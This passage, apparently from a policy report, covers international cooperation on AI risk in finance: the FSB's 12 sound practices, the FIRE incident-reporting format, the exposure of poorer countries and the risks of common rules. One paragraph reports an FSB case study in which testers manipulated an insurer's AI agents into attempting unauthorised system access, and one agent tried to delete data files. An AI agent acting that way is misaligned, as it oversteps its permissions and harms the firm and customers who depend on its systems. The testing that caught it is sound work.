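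The stronger argument is that delay does harm too. Suppose that without the filings tool, staff have time to read 1,000 randomly chosen filings and would find about ten problems. With the tool, they could find 76, even if they wrongly dismissed one in five of the correct flags. Waiting a year for a perfect tool would then leave 66 more problems undiscovered. The real difference would be smaller, because supervisors already focus on the banks that worry them most, but it could still be large.

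Supervisors who run their own AI tools also learn what to ask banks about theirs. Bains and colleagues point out that an authority with experience validating models and governing data can better judge whether a bank does these things well.

A cautious start with the filings tool needn't mean a long delay. Staff who can read 1,000 filings a year could check all 590 flagged filings, then read 410 unflagged ones, including those of the largest banks. They would probably find far more problems than before, and after a year the central bank would have its own evidence of how often the tool and its reviewers were wrong.

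## What can countries do together that none can do alone?

A country can supervise its own banks well and still be harmed by an attack that starts at a foreign supplier or at a bank abroad with weaker defences. Countries can lower that risk by sharing information about incidents, agreeing on what they expect of firms, and helping the places with the fewest specialists. By December 2026 they had made some progress, mostly on guidance, but the international bodies involved work mainly by persuasion.

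### Why national action falls short

In February 2016, hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the central bank's dollars. They asked for almost $1 billion, and $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. They did this without breaking into any computer in New York and without modern AI.

Adrian and colleagues argue in their June staff note that resilience should not depend on "the weakest-link jurisdiction". A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a bank has connected offices in ten countries, and an intruder who gets into one can reach the rest. In nine countries the yearly chance of a break-in is 1%, and in the tenth it is 20%. If break-ins are independent, then:

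chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.80) ≈ 27%

Halving the risk at all nine safer offices lowers the total only to about 24%, while halving it at the tenth office alone lowers the total to about 18%. The nine countries would gain more from helping the tenth than from improving their own defences, although their voters may find that hard to accept.

AI suppliers and financial markets cross borders too. A supervisor in Nairobi or Lisbon can question a local bank about its AI model, but the developer may be in California. An exchange can halt trading in a share, but investors can still sell related assets in another country. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote in August that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

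### Who does what, and with what power

| Body | Members | Work that bears on AI in finance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the main financial centres | Coordinates policy, monitors AI adoption, reviews national cyber rules | Its decisions are not binding. Members review one another. |
| Basel Committee | Central banks and bank supervisors | Sets standards for banks' capital, and principles for operational resilience | Standards become law only when countries adopt them |
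| IOSCO | Securities regulators from most countries | Studies AI in capital markets and gives supervisors tools | Standards are not binding, but most members have agreed to share evidence for investigations |
| Group of Seven (G7) | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Works on cyber threats and rehearses responses to attacks | Political agreement |
| Group of Twenty (G20) | Large rich and emerging economies | Requests reports from the FSB and others, and backs their proposals | Political agreement |
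| IMF | 191 countries | Reviews economies and financial sectors, trains officials, lends | Advice is not binding, but loans can carry conditions |

Internationally agreed standards can be slow to become law. The Basel Committee completed its last big package of capital rules in 2017 and later set January 2023 as the starting date, which the EU, the UK and the US all missed. AI models change too quickly for that timetable. Joint exercises and shared incident reports are better suited to the problem because authorities can start them without waiting for parliaments.

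IOSCO has moved faster, partly because it has issued only guidance. In March 2025 it published a consultation report on AI. Market participants in IOSCO's surveys rated cybersecurity as the biggest AI-related risk, according to Adrian and colleagues. In May 2026 IOSCO published a toolkit for supervisors, which the banking lobby GFMA (2026) cites in a letter to the FSB.

The FSB plans to write fewer new policies. Bailey (2025), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, announced a shift towards monitoring whether countries carry out reforms they have already agreed. This shift could help with cyber defence, where many principles exist but practice varies, though it also makes a new global rulebook for AI less likely.

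### The FSB's sound practices for AI

The FSB had promised a report on sound practices for AI by the end of 2026. It published a draft on 10 June, took comments until 22 July and released the final version on 15 October. The table paraphrases the 12 practices as listed in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The first four apply to the whole firm, and the other eight to particular uses of AI.

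| Practice | What a firm should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | Make AI fit the business plan and the level of risk the firm accepts |
| 2. Accountability | Decide who is responsible for AI and its risks |
| 3. Risk management | Add AI to existing controls and record where the firm uses it |
| 4. Adaptability | Update skills and controls as the technology changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Judge how important and risky each use is, before launch and afterwards |
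| 6. Selection | Choose a model that suits the task and its risks |
| 7. Data | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| 8. Explainability | Prefer explainable models where appropriate, and add controls elsewhere |
| 9. Performance | Test and monitor each system regularly |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the system's risk, complexity and autonomy |
| 11. Cybersecurity | Test for AI-related threats and share information about them |
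| 12. Suppliers | Check suppliers' quality, concentration in the supply chain and backup plans |

Firms don't have to adopt any of the practices. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes the list as a menu and says it is not an international standard. A large bank that uses AI in a critical service may need stronger controls, while a small insurer that uses a chatbot to summarise documents may need only some of the practices.

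After the consultation, the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one FSB case study, DIGIT reports, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer learned this before customers depended on the agents, which is a good argument for practice 9.

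The main weakness for financial stability is that each of the FSB's 12 draft practices is written for individual firms, so ten banks could follow them all and still choose the same fraud model. The draft's purpose was also narrower than some headlines suggested. The FSB did not develop the practices to deal with risks from frontier models, although some would help, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

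Even so, a voluntary list can help a supervisor with few staff. The supervisor can ask a bank which of the 12 items it left out and why, without first writing its own rules.

### A common format for reporting incidents

In April 2025 the FSB published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of fields for reports on cyberattacks and other operational failures. Countries can adopt all, part or none of it.

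Suppose attackers use a flaw in a supplier's software to stop a bank's card payments in six countries. With FIRE, reporting could work like this:

1. The bank checks what each country requires it to report, and how soon. FIRE leaves those decisions to national authorities.
2. It sends each supervisor a first report with the same basic facts, such as when the trouble began and which services have stopped.
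3. As its engineers learn more, the bank updates the report with the cause, the supplier involved and the expected recovery time.
4. When services are back, it sends a final report on the underlying cause, the damage and the repairs.
5. Supervisors compare the reports with those from other banks and, where the law allows, from other countries.

A common format saves the bank's staff time during a crisis. If six countries each ask 50 questions, and 40 on each list cover the same facts in different words, staff have to write 300 answers. With shared fields, they write 100, made up of 40 common answers and 60 national ones.

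The larger benefit comes in the fifth step. Imagine that the same flaw hits one bank in each of eight countries. Each supervisor sees a single incident, which could easily be bad luck. A computer can match the eight reports within seconds if they all name the supplier in the same field, but if one bank writes "card gateway fault" and another "vendor outage", someone has to notice the connection. Capacity reported a similar point about fraud from IMF discussions in April, that without standard data formats and better sharing, AI fraud-detection tools work in isolation and miss attacks that cross borders.

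FIRE does not set a common reporting deadline. American banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator once they decide an incident is serious enough. EU firms have four hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it. In a fast attack, European supervisors could be comparing reports a day before their American colleagues receive any. Adrian and colleagues therefore want countries to align their reporting thresholds as well as their definitions.

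FIRE also doesn't require supervisors to share reports with anyone. To share them, countries need confidentiality agreements, which are harder to write than a reporting form.

### Why poorer countries are more exposed

Banks in emerging and developing economies run much of the same software as banks in rich countries, so the same flaws affect them. They usually have fewer security specialists, and their supervisors have smaller budgets. Adrian and colleagues expect these banks to lag in installing patches, even when a software maker sends a patch to every customer at once.

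The formula from the chapter on cyberattacks shows the effect of slower patching. Suppose the number of exposed banks halves every 10 days in a rich country and every 30 days in a poorer one.

| Situation | Still exposed, rich country | Still exposed, poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need 60 days | 2% | 25% |
| Attackers need 5 days | 71% | 89% |
| Attackers need 5 days, and AI helps the rich country's banks halve their exposure daily | 3% | 89% |

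Faster attacks alone leave both countries in trouble. The gap between them becomes very large only in the last row, where one country gets strong defensive tools and the other doesn't. These speeds are invented, but they suggest that access to tools matters at least as much as access to patches. Adrian and colleagues worry that access to the strongest defensive tools, such as Mythos, may stay concentrated in a few places and firms.

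Many of these banks also depend on small vendors for custom-made software, which tends to get fixed more slowly. They have some protection because AI is less effective against custom systems than against widely used ones. Banks can also add checks around a weak program, such as closer monitoring of large transfers. But if a small vendor serves a country's main payment system, one unrepaired flaw can threaten every bank connected to it.

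Adrian and colleagues suggest starting with those vendors. Because computing power is scarce in many of these countries, they would use frontier AI tools to search the software behind payment and settlement systems first. If one vendor supplies payment software to 12 countries, finding and fixing a flaw once could protect all of them, while a training course in each country would leave the flaw in place.

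The IMF offers these countries advice, training and a place to meet. It also wants rules that a supervisor with a small staff can apply. Georgieva wrote in October that priorities should depend on how mature a country's cyber defences are. A country without a reliable list of its banks' critical systems should probably make one before buying an AI tool to defend them.

Funding is a harder problem. Georgieva mentioned financial support "when necessary", but only as part of the IMF's main job of helping countries with macroeconomic trouble. An IMF loan could help a country that ran short of foreign currency after an attack, but it is a poor way to pay for security engineers every year. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index rates advanced economies as three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries, and training for officials can do little to close that gap. Developers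 and the governments that influence them, not the IMF, decide who may use the most capable models.

Poorer countries also have less say in the rules, since most are not members of the FSB. They can take part through its Regional Consultative Groups. The FSB (2026) has appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, the governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on how to make better use of these groups.

### International meetings since July

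Around the time of Adrian's post, Asia-Pacific central banks said at a meeting of 11 monetary authorities that AI risks called for "vigilance, agility", Central Banking reported. Singapore and Thailand signed an anti-fraud agreement alongside the meeting. An agreement between two authorities is narrower than a regional statement, but it gives specific people a reason to contact each other.

In August, Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before they met in Asheville, North Carolina (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). His main warning was about cyber risk. According to the FSB's (2026) summary, he asked authorities to support the safe release of AI models, and asked financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. The first request goes beyond the usual powers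 of financial supervisors, who rarely have a say in when a developer releases a model. Many countries have no rules on deploying advanced models (Wealth Professional, *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*).

At the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok in October, Georgieva compared AI to a Formula 1 car that needs barriers to protect the crowd. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the situation was worse, with the cars racing at night and perhaps without brakes. He added that companies alone should not make these decisions, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*. The discussion was about AI in general and gave supervisors little to act on. The FSB's final list of practices, which it delivered to the G20 the same week, was more practical. Basar (2026) reported in *FSB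 Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that the FSB expects safe adoption of AI to remain an important part of its work in 2027.

At the IMF's conference with the People's Bank of China on 3 December, Georgieva again called for investment in cyber defence and also asked central banks to watch financial exposures closely. She said that no country could solve these problems alone in a network with almost no physical borders, according to 葛. By making these requests alongside China's central bank, she reached an audience that the G7 can't.

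### Secrecy, rivalry and different rules

A bank that admits to an attack may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has good reason to say as little as the law allows. A government may also hesitate to tell others how attackers got into its payment system, especially before anyone has repaired the flaw. Authorities can partly avoid this problem by sharing technical clues, such as the address an attack came from, without naming the victim. Other banks can then check their own systems, but they can't judge whether the victim can still pay its debts.

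Rivalry between the United States and China makes sharing even harder. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days. Foreign suppliers may fear that Chinese intelligence will learn of a flaw before they have fixed it. China has grounds for suspicion too, since the WannaCry attack of 2017 used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use. Both countries belong to the FSB, the Basel Committee and the G20, but a government is unlikely to describe an unrepaired flaw at a meeting its main rival attends. The G7 can probably share more, but China is not a member. The two countries could more easily agree on what to do during an outage, such as whom to call if payments between their banks stop, because neither would have to reveal a secret.

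National rules also differ. The EU has binding law on AI, while American regulators want lighter oversight of uses with little risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for less oversight of such uses, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. She also chairs the FSB committee that received comments on the sound practices, so it is not surprising that the practices leave firms so much choice. A global bank may have to document one credit model in several ways, which takes specialists away from testing it. One advantage of different rules is that countries can see which approach works before they copy it.

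### Could common rules make firms more alike?

If every country required the same method for measuring risk, banks and funds might all reach the same limit and sell at the same moment. Danielsson and several other economists raised this objection to international bank rules as early as 2001. AI could increase the danger, since programs can act on a limit within seconds.

Even a small rise in correlation would matter. In the earlier example of 100 traders whose orders have a correlation of 0.1, a common rule that raised the correlation to 0.2 would increase the typical imbalance between their purchases and sales by almost 40%, from about 33 to 46 times the size of a single order. In a panic, the gain from better-tested models might not make up for the larger imbalance.

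The objection applies to some rules much more than others. A global list of approved trading models would directly influence what a fund buys, while a common incident form or a shared deadline for restoring payments would not. The FSB's advice to prefer explainable models falls in between, because only a few simple methods are easy to explain and many firms could end up using the same ones. The FSB softens this advice by leaving the choice to each firm and accepting extra controls as an alternative to explainability.

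GFMA also doesn't want the practices to become detailed rules. Its members would save money without such rules, but the argument about diversity is still sound. Before countries agree on a common limit for AI trading, they could test it in the kind of simulated market proposed earlier for stress tests and measure whether it makes orders more alike.
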